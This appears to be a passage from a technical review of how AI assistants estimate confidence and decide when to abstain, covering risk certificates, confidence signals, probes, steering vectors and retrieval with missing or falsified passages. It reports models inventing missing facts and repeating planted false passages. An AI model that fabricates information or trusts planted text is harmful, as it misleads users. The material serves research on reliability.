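*CAP* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) adapts to the question instead of to user feedback. It uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that chooses a conformal risk level for each question. The assistant then gives a single answer, a set of possible answers or an abstention. The method kept set coverage at its 90% target and distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than a fixed risk level did. However, it assumes that future questions will resemble the ones used to train and check the policy, and it still targets average set coverage,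 not the error rate among single answers.

### What a certificate should state

A certificate should give enough detail for someone to judge whether it applies to their own questions. For a drug-information assistant, it might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | 1,500 questions drawn at random from those that US users asked in September 2026 |
| System | The model version, prompt, document collection and threshold, all fixed before the test |
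| Labels | Two pharmacists checked every released answer against the current drug label |
| Error rate | Selective risk of at most 0.7% (two errors in 900 answers) |
| Coverage | 60% |
| Groups | For questions about children, selective risk of at most 2.5% (no errors in 120 answers) |
| Date | Tested in October 2026; repeat after any change to the system, or within six months |

Each bound holds separately at 95% confidence. The bound for children is higher, even though the pharmacists found no errors, because it is based on far fewer answers.

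Liu and colleagues recommend naming both the grader that set the threshold and the one that tested it. The certificate should also state coverage. With a 5% limit, the full system that Saeed and colleagues tested had no violations on changed questions, but it answered none of them with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) therefore propose certifying minimum coverage along with the error rate, and issuing no certificate if the system can't meet both.

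The certificate also has to specify which error rate it limits, because the same two errors in this example would equally support a claim that the joint error rate is at most 0.4%.

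## How well models can tell that they may be wrong

How many questions an assistant can answer within a certified error limit depends largely on how well its confidence score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. There are five main ways to get such a score:

| Signal | How to compute it | Extra cost per question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Combine the probabilities of the tokens in the answer | Almost none | Token probabilities |
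| P(True) | Ask the model whether its answer is correct and read the probability of "True" | One short pass through the model | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage | A few tokens | Text only |
| Agreement | Generate several answers and compare their meanings | Often five to ten more answers, plus the comparisons | Text only |
| Probe | Run a small classifier on the model's internal activations | Almost none after training | The model's internals and labelled answers |

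### Token probabilities

The cheapest score uses the probabilities that the model has already assigned to its own words. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* compared two versions on multiple-choice questions. One adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each option, and the other averages them so that long options aren't at a disadvantage. If option i gets the score sᵢ, the model's confidence in it is

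$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1}+\cdots+e^{s_K}}$$

and the model picks the option with the highest confidence.

On the ARC-Challenge science questions, Qwen-7B's summed score had an AUROC of 0.753, while its averaged score had only 0.555, barely above chance. One likely reason is that averaging shrinks the differences between options by an amount that depends on their length. If one option is 148 times as likely as the only alternative, the summed score gives it a confidence of 99%. The averaged score gives it 92% if both options have two tokens and 62% if both have ten, so the averaged score partly measures the options' length.

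A score that ranks answers fairly well can still be badly calibrated. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA, adapted to have four options each. GPT-4o got 63.7% right, but its raw probabilities differed from its accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. This figure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged across groups of answers with similar confidence.

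Kumaran and colleagues corrected the probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant chosen on other questions. For GPT-4o the constant was 4.1, enough to turn 98% confidence between two options into about 72%. The calibration error fell to 4 points. The AUROC was 0.746 before and after, since dividing by a constant hardly changes the ranking. (The paper also gives an AUROC of 0.90, but for the questions used to choose the constant.)

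A correct answer to an open-ended question can get a low score because its probability is split among many possible phrasings. For example, "every six hours" and "wait 6 hours between doses" are the same answer, but the model assigns a separate probability to each.

### Asking the model to check its answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked models whether their own answers were correct and used the probability of the reply "True" as a score, P(True). The score counts only the two permitted replies, "True" and "False". If the next token is "True" with probability 0.6 and "False" with probability 0.2, P(True) is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. According to Kirichenko and colleagues' summary, larger models gave better-calibrated probabilities of this kind when given the right prompt.

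Such a check greatly improved on the averaged token score when Qwen-7B answered ARC-Challenge. It helped much less on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The summed token score, which needs no second pass, is a harder standard to beat:

| Test | Score | AUROC | Error at 80% coverage | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Averaged tokens | 0.555 | 36.9% | 0.9% |
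| | P(True) | 0.886 | 27.1% | 46.3% |
| | Summed tokens | 0.753 | 23.5% | 33.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Averaged tokens | 0.593 | 44.4% | 0.4% |
| | P(True) | 0.667 | 39.5% | 0.3% |
| | Summed tokens | 0.742 | 37.5% | 11.8% |

On ARC-Challenge, the summed score left fewer errors than P(True) at 80% coverage, even though it was worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. It must have picked better answers. P(True) checked the answers that the averaged score had picked, and only 60.2% of those were correct. Even a perfect ranking of them would leave 24.8% wrong at 80% coverage, compared with 23.5% for the summed score. P(True) was more useful at a strict error limit, where it let the model answer 46% of questions instead of 33%.

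On TruthfulQA, P(True) made some models worse at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones. TinyLlama's AUROC fell from 0.562 to 0.363, which means it was usually more confident in its wrong answers. With Qwen-1.5B, rewording the check raised the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* suggests that a model may detect an error in its reasoning but miss a fluent but false answer. A model that has learned a misconception will probably repeat it when checking the answer. The two tests differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove this explanation.

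### Stated confidence

Developers often can't get token probabilities from commercial models, but they can always ask for a percentage. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its own answer and had it choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain":

| Model | AUROC, token probabilities | AUROC, stated confidence | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.631 | 0.533 | 0.241 |
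| GPT-4o | 0.746 | 0.546 | 0.266 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.681 | 0.559 | 0.159 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.703 | 0.604 | 0.187 |

Recalibrating the confidence ratings on another 1,000 questions reduced the calibration error to 0.032 or less for every model. It couldn't improve how the ratings ranked the answers, which was only slightly better than chance. The models had no reasoning training, and the researchers told them not to explain their ratings.

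Newer models can do much better. In one set of tests in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.809 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.814 for Qwen3.5 397B and 0.851 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in two other sets of tests in the paper, Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.696 and 0.670. A similar drop in AUROC nearly doubled the loss of correct answers in the simulation by Yona and colleagues. An operator therefore has to measure AUROC on the kind of question that users will ask.

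The same paper shows that calibration is easier to improve than discrimination. Its own method, XConf, reduced Qwen3.5's calibration error from 0.087 to 0.011 in the first set of tests but raised its AUROC only from 0.814 to 0.832.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Saying "90%" costs 0.01 when the answer is correct and 0.81 when it is wrong. Someone who guessed among the four options and always said "25%" would score 0.1875 on average.

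Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, and five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. Google's older 2.5 models did better than that, so a newer model may need a stricter threshold than the one it replaces. More reasoning seemed to help GPT-5, which scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards accuracy as well as self-knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by assigning 82.7% confidence to every answer. It scored 0.103, which shows that its confidence distinguished some of its wrong answers from its correct ones. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105 with only 70.5% accuracy. Assigning 70.5% confidence to every answer would have given the volunteer 0.208, so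 the volunteer had a much better idea than Gemini of which answers were wrong.

A quarter of the questions were also impossible to answer without having been there, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. Models usually identified their answers to these as guesses and gave their confidence as 25%. A misremembered drug dose is probably harder for a model to detect, because nothing in the question indicates that the answer is wrong.

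*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models have also improved in another way. When they judge whether a text is faithful to its source, their verdicts match their stated confidence more closely than earlier models' verdicts did. Their stated confidence is therefore a better guide to their verdicts, but a consistent model can still be overconfident.

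### Agreement between samples

Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness, and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, grouped the answers by meaning, so that different phrasings of one answer count together. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. If a share q_c of the samples falls in group c, the semantic entropy is

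$$H=-\sum_c q_c\ln q_c$$

Suppose eight of ten sampled answers give the Tylenol interval as six hours and two give it as four. The entropy of the answers is then 0.50. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The assistant abstains when the entropy is too high.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on trivia and medical questions with four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The method's AUROC on TriviaQA was between 0.75 and 0.88. But Qwen3-4B gave many wrong answers with an entropy of zero, the same score as its most reliable correct answers.

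Agreement between samples can't expose these errors, because it measures only how often the model gives the same answer. Suppose a model answers "four hours" on 99% of attempts at the Tylenol question, and correctly answers "Canberra" on 99% of attempts at the capital of Australia. In both cases, ten samples will all agree about 90% of the time. Taking 1,000 samples would only estimate the 99% more precisely. To tell which answer is wrong, the assistant needs information from another source, such as the drug label.

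Consistent errors also limit how far the operator can reduce the selective risk. Suppose all ten samples agree on 60% of questions, and 8% of those unanimous answers are wrong. No threshold can be stricter than unanimity, so the operator can't get the error rate below 8% except by abstaining on everything. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues probably reached such a limit with their plain match count on TriviaQA.

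Phillips and colleagues found a similar lower limit on the error rate of Ministral 8B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. With entropy-based scores, the model could not get below 15% while still answering a useful share of questions. When they tuned the threshold for a stricter target on one set of questions, the error rate on new questions was well above that target.

Measuring agreement also takes more computation than asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage, and it may not work better for newer models. In the first set of tests in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, agreement among ten samples had a higher AUROC than stated confidence for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.810 against 0.785), but a lower one for Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.734 against 0.809) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.749 against 0.851).

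### Probes on internal activations

A model's internal activations can contain information that its answers don't reveal. To read it, researchers record the activations for questions with known answers and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether the model will be right. Phillips and colleagues used logistic regression on the activations produced as the model read the question:

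| Model | AUROC on TriviaQA, semantic entropy | AUROC on TriviaQA, probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Neither semantic entropy nor the probe was better for every model. The two scores were only moderately correlated, and among answers with zero semantic entropy, the probe often rated the wrong ones as riskier. Combining the scores generally improved the ranking and brought actual error rates closer to their targets, including for Ministral on BioASQ. The main exception was MedicalQA, the hardest of the three tests, where adding the probe to semantic entropy didn't reliably bring the error rate closer to its target.

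Probes take little compute to run, but they need access to the model's internals and labelled answers. They also may not predict correctness any better than the model's output does. A probe that Kumaran and colleagues trained on Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of at most 0.59 for predicting correct answers, slightly below the 0.63 from the model's token probabilities.

### Judging a question before answering it

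A model could also assess its chances of being right before it writes an answer, which would avoid a bad attempt. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question, a score they called P(IK), for "I know". In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had models choose between attempting a question and passing it to a stronger system. They labelled each question by letting the model try it five times, then compared the model's choices with those labels.

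With prompting alone, Qwen3-4B was poor at recognising which questions it could solve. Its macro-F1 score (1 is perfect), which gives equal weight to recognising solvable and unsolvable questions, was 0.51 on mathematics and 0.42 on science. A model that could solve 82% of the questions and attempted all of them would score 0.45. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices, Qwen3-4B scored 0.80 on mathematics and 0.64 on science, with no loss of problem-solving ability on average.

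The trained model did only slightly better than methods that first generate answers. On mathematics, agreement among five answers scored 0.78, the lowest token probability in a single answer 0.76, and semantic entropy 0.75. The trained model's advantage was that it could decide in about 151 tokens, without generating a full solution.

This kind of self-assessment suits routing better than high-stakes abstention. In mathematics, Yang and colleagues counted a question as solvable if at least one of five attempts was correct. A model that is right only 20% of the time would pass that test for 67% of questions. A threshold of 0.95 would require training labels from a much stricter test. None of the six models they trained, which had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, scored above 0.69 in science.

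### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

The scores so far mostly come from questions that have a correct answer. Users also ask questions that rest on a false premise or leave out a necessary fact. AbstentionBench, a benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, contains more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some had no answer to begin with. The researchers created others by deleting necessary information from ordinary mathematics and science problems.

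AbstentionBench tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions about unknown facts to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion. A small language model graded the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models may not be real.

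Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training made models worse at abstaining. Abstention was on average 24% lower in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models from which they were made. It fell even in mathematics, where reasoning training had improved accuracy. When a problem lacked necessary information, one of the models, s1.1, invented it and then solved the problem. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

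The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning text but still gave a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that training which rewards correct final answers biases models towards giving one. In a separate series of training checkpoints, abstention fell after the stage that used such rewards, which supports this explanation. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model without causing many needless abstentions. The models are now old, but Ren and colleagues found a similar problem in 2026, when the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B failed to recognise its limits.

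An ordinary confidence score may not detect unanswerable questions at all. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, sorted questions into those a model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly, and those with no answer. Token probabilities separated the correct answers from the rest, but barely distinguished wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs across five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters:

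| Signal | Correct or wrong answer (SelfAware) | Answerable or not (SelfAware) | Sound or false premise (CREPE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using token probabilities | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model if it can answer correctly | not tested | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Probe on internal activations | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Words of the question alone | not tested | 0.87 | 0.59 |

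The probe's near-perfect results on SelfAware are misleading. The dataset's unanswerable questions are often philosophical, so even a classifier that sees only the words of the question reaches 0.87. CREPE is a fairer test because all its questions come from the same Reddit forum, and about a quarter happen to rest on a false premise. The probe still did better than the other signals there, but by a much smaller margin.

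These results don't mean that Chow's rule needs two thresholds. An answer can be correct only if the question has one, so

$$P(\text{correct})=P(\text{answerable})\times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{answerable})$$

If a question has an 80% chance of being answerable, and the draft answer would then have a 98% chance of being correct, the overall probability of a correct answer is about 0.78. With a threshold of t = 0.95, the assistant should abstain. Token probabilities mostly reflect the 98%, so they should not be used as estimates of the overall probability.

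Wagner tested both ways of combining the signals, aiming to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and release at most half of the wrong answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, a threshold on token probabilities alone released 31% of the correct answers. Separate thresholds for the two signals released 75%, and a single score that combined them released 81%. The test included only 16 correct answers, so the last two figures differ by one answer. Releasing half of all wrong answers would be far too permissive for medical questions. Separate signals can still help an assistant decide whether to search again or correct a false premise.

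Telling a model to look for false premises can also make it challenge sound ones. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B challenged none of the false premises in a sample from CREPE. When the prompt asked it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound ones, for example by denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic. When Wagner used the probe to choose which questions got this prompt, the model challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones. If a quarter of questions have a false premise, about half of the challenges would be justified with the probe, compared with 30% when every question gets the prompt.

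### Changing the signal inside a model

A score that predicts abstention may have nothing to do with why the model abstains. To test for a causal link, researchers change something inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes.

Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same 1,000 questions again, this time with a fifth option to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6%, and it was more likely to abstain on questions where its confidence had been lower in the earlier test. Confidence predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did. But accuracy rose only from 63.7% in the earlier test to 69.1% on the questions GPT-4o answered this time. If it would otherwise have given the same answers as before, about 60% of its abstentions replaced a correct answer.

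They then intervened in Gemma 3 27B, whose internals are open. They took 25 questions where Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 where the preference was slight, and subtracted the second group's average activations from the first's. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference should reflect confidence more than correctness. Adding this vector to the model's activations on new questions should make it more confident, and subtracting it should make it less confident.

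Across 500 other questions, the model abstained 28.2% of the time without any intervention. Lowering its confidence the most increased that rate to 66.5%, and raising its confidence the most reduced it to 7.0%. The vector therefore has a strong causal effect on whether this model abstains, whatever the vector represents.

The vector may partly encode the choice to abstain, not just confidence, because Kumaran and colleagues built it from the gap between the best answer and the option to abstain. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from that option to the real answers. However, Gemma chose whichever option was most probable, so measuring this shift is nearly the same as measuring the outcome. The GPT-4o result is better evidence that confidence comes first, because the researchers measured confidence before the model could abstain.

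The intervention also did little to make abstention more accurate. With confidence at its highest, Gemma answered 93% of the questions and got 53.7% of those right. With confidence at its lowest, it answered 33.5% and got 59.2% of those right. Lowering confidence therefore removed about as many correct answers as wrong ones (30% and 29% of all questions).

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions with and without answers. Just before each reply began, they compared the model's score for the most likely first token of an answer with its score for the most likely first token of an abstention, such as the first word of "Don't know". Which score was higher matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of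 cases.

To find which parts of the models promote answering or abstaining, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and each feed-forward block, the two main kinds of component in these models. They trained the gates to favour answering when a question had an answer and abstaining when it didn't. They then applied pressure to open every gate, and separately to close every gate. Components whose gates stayed open under pressure to close promote answering, and those whose gates stayed closed under pressure to open promote abstaining. Together, these components made up a median of 5.2% of each model. Those that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers. Those that promote abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse a decision to answer.

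Nguyen and colleagues tested these roles by making the components stronger or weaker. On average, the unmodified models wrongly answered 29.6% of unanswerable questions and wrongly abstained on 32.0% of answerable ones. Strengthening the abstention components by up to three times reduced wrong answers to 19.7% but raised wrong abstentions to 41.5%. Strengthening the answering components had the opposite effect. As with Gemma, the intervention mostly changed the models' threshold for abstaining and did little to improve their ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

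Reading the components worked better than amplifying them. A small classifier trained on their individual contributions made the right choice on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the models' own preferences, and reduced wrongful abstention to 12.7%. It also improved the results of two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters. An existing probe that reads the full activations had an average AUROC of 0.838, compared with the classifier's 0.864, so much of this information is available without finding the circuit. Nguyen and colleagues studied only whether a question could be answered, so neither result shows how to catch a wrong answer to an answerable question, such as how long to wait between Tylenol doses.

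## Experiments with missing, partial and misleading retrieved evidence

An assistant with a search tool can look up how long to wait between Tylenol doses instead of relying on its memory. Whether it answers correctly then also depends on the search results, which may lack the answer, give only part of it or contain a mistake. Models often answer anyway, and their confidence scores may not show that anything is wrong.

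### Relevant text and sufficient text

Search tools rank text by relevance, but relevant text may not contain the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage that explains 404 errors and their causes is highly relevant but doesn't mention a laboratory.

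Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call retrieved text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. The plausible answer doesn't have to be true, because an assistant must judge the text without knowing the correct answer. A misprinted label that gave the Extra Strength interval as four hours would count as sufficient, so a check for sufficiency can't catch the error.

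To label text automatically, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro break each question into steps, work through them using the text, and then give a yes-or-no label. They compared its labels with human ones for 115 difficult pairs of question and text. With one worked example in the prompt, Gemini agreed with 93% of the human labels. FLAMe, a smaller and cheaper model, agreed with 88%. Because the sample was small, Gemini's true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 87% to 97%.

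The same 115 pairs show how three leading models of the time responded:

| Model | Sufficient text: correct / abstained / wrong | Insufficient text: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% / 1.6% / 14.3% | 9.6% / 50.0% / 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% / 4.8% / 12.7% | 23.1% / 61.5% / 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% / 11.1% / 3.2% | 9.6% / 53.8% / 36.5% |

When Gemini chose to answer, it was right 85% of the time with sufficient text and 19% of the time without it.

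Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, an open model from Google, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without any retrieved text and to 66.1% with insufficient text. The difference may overstate the harm done by the text, because the study's breakdowns compare all questions without retrieval to only those where retrieval fell short, which are probably harder.

Retrieval also makes models abstain less. On FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% of questions without documents and 18.6% with them. Much of that drop is desirable, since the documents contained enough information to answer 77.4% of the questions.

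An assistant could simply abstain whenever the text is insufficient, but it would lose many correct answers. Across three larger datasets, the strongest models were right on 35–62% of questions with insufficient text. Sometimes they already knew the answer or could fill a gap from memory, and sometimes they guessed correctly between two options. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its own answer, using logistic regression:

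$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\,s+c\,z$$

Here p is the estimated probability that the answer is correct, s is the model's confidence, and z is 1 if the text is sufficient and 0 if not. The values of a, b and c are estimated from questions with known answers. The assistant abstains when p is below the threshold.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, this raised Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered by over 10 points at the strictest thresholds, compared with using confidence alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5 points when it answered about 70% of the questions. The label made no difference for Gemma on Musique, where each question requires several facts and Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time.

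### Missing answers and false ones

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) compared missing evidence with false evidence on the same questions. Setiawan gave three open models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, five passages for each question. In the missing condition, the passages ranked highly in the search but didn't contain the answer. In the misleading condition, Setiawan took a passage that contained the correct answer, replaced that answer with a wrong one of the same type, and included the altered passage among the five. In a passage about the singer Tami Lynn, for example, Setiawan changed her name to "Anne Archer".

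The prompt told the models to abstain if the text didn't contain enough information. They answered at most 3% of questions when the answer was missing. With the false passage, they answered between 13.6% and 74.3%, depending on the model and the dataset. About 63% of these answers repeated the planted error, and only 3% were correct.

In a sense the models followed the instruction, because the false passage did contain enough information to answer. Setiawan tried four other policies, with these average results:

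| Policy | Questions answered with a false passage | Questions answered with good passages | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt doesn't mention abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Abstain if the text is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% (baseline) |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Abstain if the model's answer from memory differs | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
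| Abstain if a passage contradicts the answer from memory | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

The last column covers questions that the model answered correctly with good passages under the baseline policy. The two policies that use the model's memory stopped most of the false answers, but they also withheld a third to a half of the correct ones. The models could answer only 12% of the questions in the misleading condition without any text, so their memory was a poor standard of comparison. These policies also fail when the model has learned the same mistake that the passage contains.

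A reader can't tell from a single fluent passage that a name in it is false. To detect the error, the assistant needs a second source, or at least some idea of how reliable the collection is. If 5% of the pages in a collection get such facts wrong, the assistant should be at most about 95% confident in an answer taken from a single page, however clearly the page states it. An assistant that needs 99% confidence should therefore use current drug labels instead of the open web. The planted errors may also be harder to detect than real ones, which often appear alongside pages that contradict them.

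A model's confidence doesn't reliably fall when some of the evidence is false. *NOVA* (2026) added false passages to correct ones for two 8-billion-parameter models. Their stated confidence stayed about the same, but its calibration became much worse. Relevant but unhelpful passages tended to make the models more confident, even when the correct passage was also there.

Relevance scores are no better at detecting such problems. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) found that abstaining on the questions with the lowest relevance scores hardly improved accuracy when the evidence was biased. A separate model that judged the evidence did much better. Withholding the 20% of answers it rated lowest raised accuracy from 52.6% to 62.0%, which means only about 15% of the withheld answers were correct. But even when the system answered only half the questions, 22% of its answers were wrong, so answering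 is worthwhile only if L is below about 3.5.

### True but too general

Retrieved text can also be accurate but less specific than the question requires. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) use the example of a question about which disease lovastatin treats, where the expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia. Text stating only that the drug treats hyperlipidemia, the broader family of diseases, rules out most other answers but doesn't identify the specific disease.

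They tested this with multiple-choice questions about drugs and diseases that included an option to abstain. The pages named the exact disease, only its family, or neither:

| Model | Abstained: exact / family / neither | Share of answers correct: exact / family / neither |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% / 55.3% / 83.8% | 95.0% / 59.4% / 84.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.5% / 18.1% / 45.0% | 83.7% / 45.5% / 55.7% |
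| Granite 3.1 8B | 19.8% / 43.3% / 75.0% | 90.6% / 53.3% / 60.0% |

All three models were less accurate with a page that named only the family than with one that named neither, because they abstained on most of the questions they couldn't answer when the page named neither. The questions with family-only pages were also harder, which explains part of the difference. Rayeed and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each result with the model's response to the same question without a page. After the correction, naming the family still reduced abstention by 13.8 percentage points. Wrong answers rose by 7.7 points and correct answers by 6.1, so the extra answers did more good than harm only if L is below about 0.8.

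To confirm the cause, the researchers edited 130 pages that named the exact disease. Abstention was 17.4 points lower when they replaced the disease's name with the name of its family than when they deleted the sentence naming it.

A stricter confidence cut-off helps little because the models' confidence was less informative on pages that named only the disease family, with an AUROC of 0.66–0.72, compared with 0.73–0.87 on pages that named the exact disease. A larger, 14-billion-parameter model was no more accurate on the family-only pages. Telling the models to abstain when a page named only a broad category raised abstention by 15.2 points on those pages, but also by 9.1 points on pages that named the exact disease.

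In a smaller test without answer options, the models never named the exact disease when the page covered only its family, but 17.5–45.0% of their replies named the family. A family name such as "hyperlipidemia" may be a useful answer, and the page fully supports it, so an assistant can sometimes give an answer as specific as its source allows instead of abstaining. This isn't always safe. A page about acetaminophen in general might give an interval of four to six hours between doses, which would be too short for Extra Strength Tylenol.

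Rayeed and colleagues also tried to find the exact disease by looking up its family in an ontology, a structured catalogue of diseases. The list of diseases in the family contained the answer 98.5% of the time when they supplied the right family, but the system found a correct disease for only 26.8% of the facts when it had to identify the family and choose from the list itself.

### Checking the evidence before answering

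Small models abstain much less often when only part of the evidence is missing. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 open models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0–99.3% of 300 questions with insufficient text, and declined up to 29.7% of 300 questions with sufficient text.

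Setiawan's models answered almost none of the questions with missing evidence. This probably differs from Chen and colleagues' result because less support remained in the text. Setiawan left out every passage that supported the answer, whereas Chen and colleagues often removed only one. If the question is when the director of *Parasite* was born, the text left after removing one passage might still name the director but not give the year of birth.

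A check that looks for gaps in the retrieved evidence before the model writes an answer is easy to overrate if it is tested on irrelevant text. On one dataset, counting the words shared by the question and the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.573 when the unanswerable questions were ones that people had written about the same passage.

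Their own check, RINSE, estimates whether the text covers every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether the passages are sufficient when read together. Its average score across six datasets was 0.837, which means it ranked sufficient text above insufficient text in about 84% of pairs. GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, scored 0.784 with Joren and colleagues' prompt. The comparison somewhat favours RINSE because GPT-6 Luna was limited to yes-or-no outputs, which produced many ties, and each tie counted as half.

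Methods that rely on the model's generated answer did worst on NeoQA, the dataset (of six) where they were most needed. NeoQA asks about invented news events, so a model can't know the answers from training. Four of these methods, including P(True) and semantic entropy, scored between 0.503 and 0.520 because the model was about as confident when the necessary article was missing as when it was present. RINSE scored 0.773. The four methods used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, so they might work better with a larger one.

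Ranking text well doesn't guarantee good decisions about when to answer. When Chen and colleagues used RINSE to decide whether each of the 12 models should answer, the models answered fewer questions with insufficient text (51.1%, down from 63.6%), but also fewer with sufficient text (78.3%, down from 86.1%).

Suppose every answer from insufficient text is wrong and every answer from sufficient text is correct. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the check is worth using when L is above about 0.6. If only 10% of questions have insufficient text, L must be above about 5.6, because the check then withholds many more correct answers than wrong ones. L would usually be higher than 5.6 in a high-stakes service, but an assistant that still answers half of the questions that have insufficient text needs further safeguards.

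### Searching for answers that don't exist

Some questions cannot be answered, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Giving the models a search tool raised their average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered their abstention rate on the unanswerable half from 54.7% to 47.7%.

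Much of that decline came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which abstained on only 27.5% of the unanswerable questions when it could search. The other eight models abstained on an average of 52.7% without search and 50.2% with it. For most of the models, search reduced abstention only slightly, but it didn't help them recognise unanswerable questions either.

Abstention varied far more with what the search returned. When all the documents that had been classified seemed to support an answer, the models abstained on 16–20% of the unanswerable questions. When all of them indicated that the question had no answer, the models abstained on 89–99%. The two groups contained different questions, so the documents may not explain the whole gap. Documents indicating that a question had no answer made up only 13–22% of the results, since people rarely write pages about unanswerable questions. When Xie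 and colleagues added ten documents of this kind per question to the collection, abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search tool ranked them too low.

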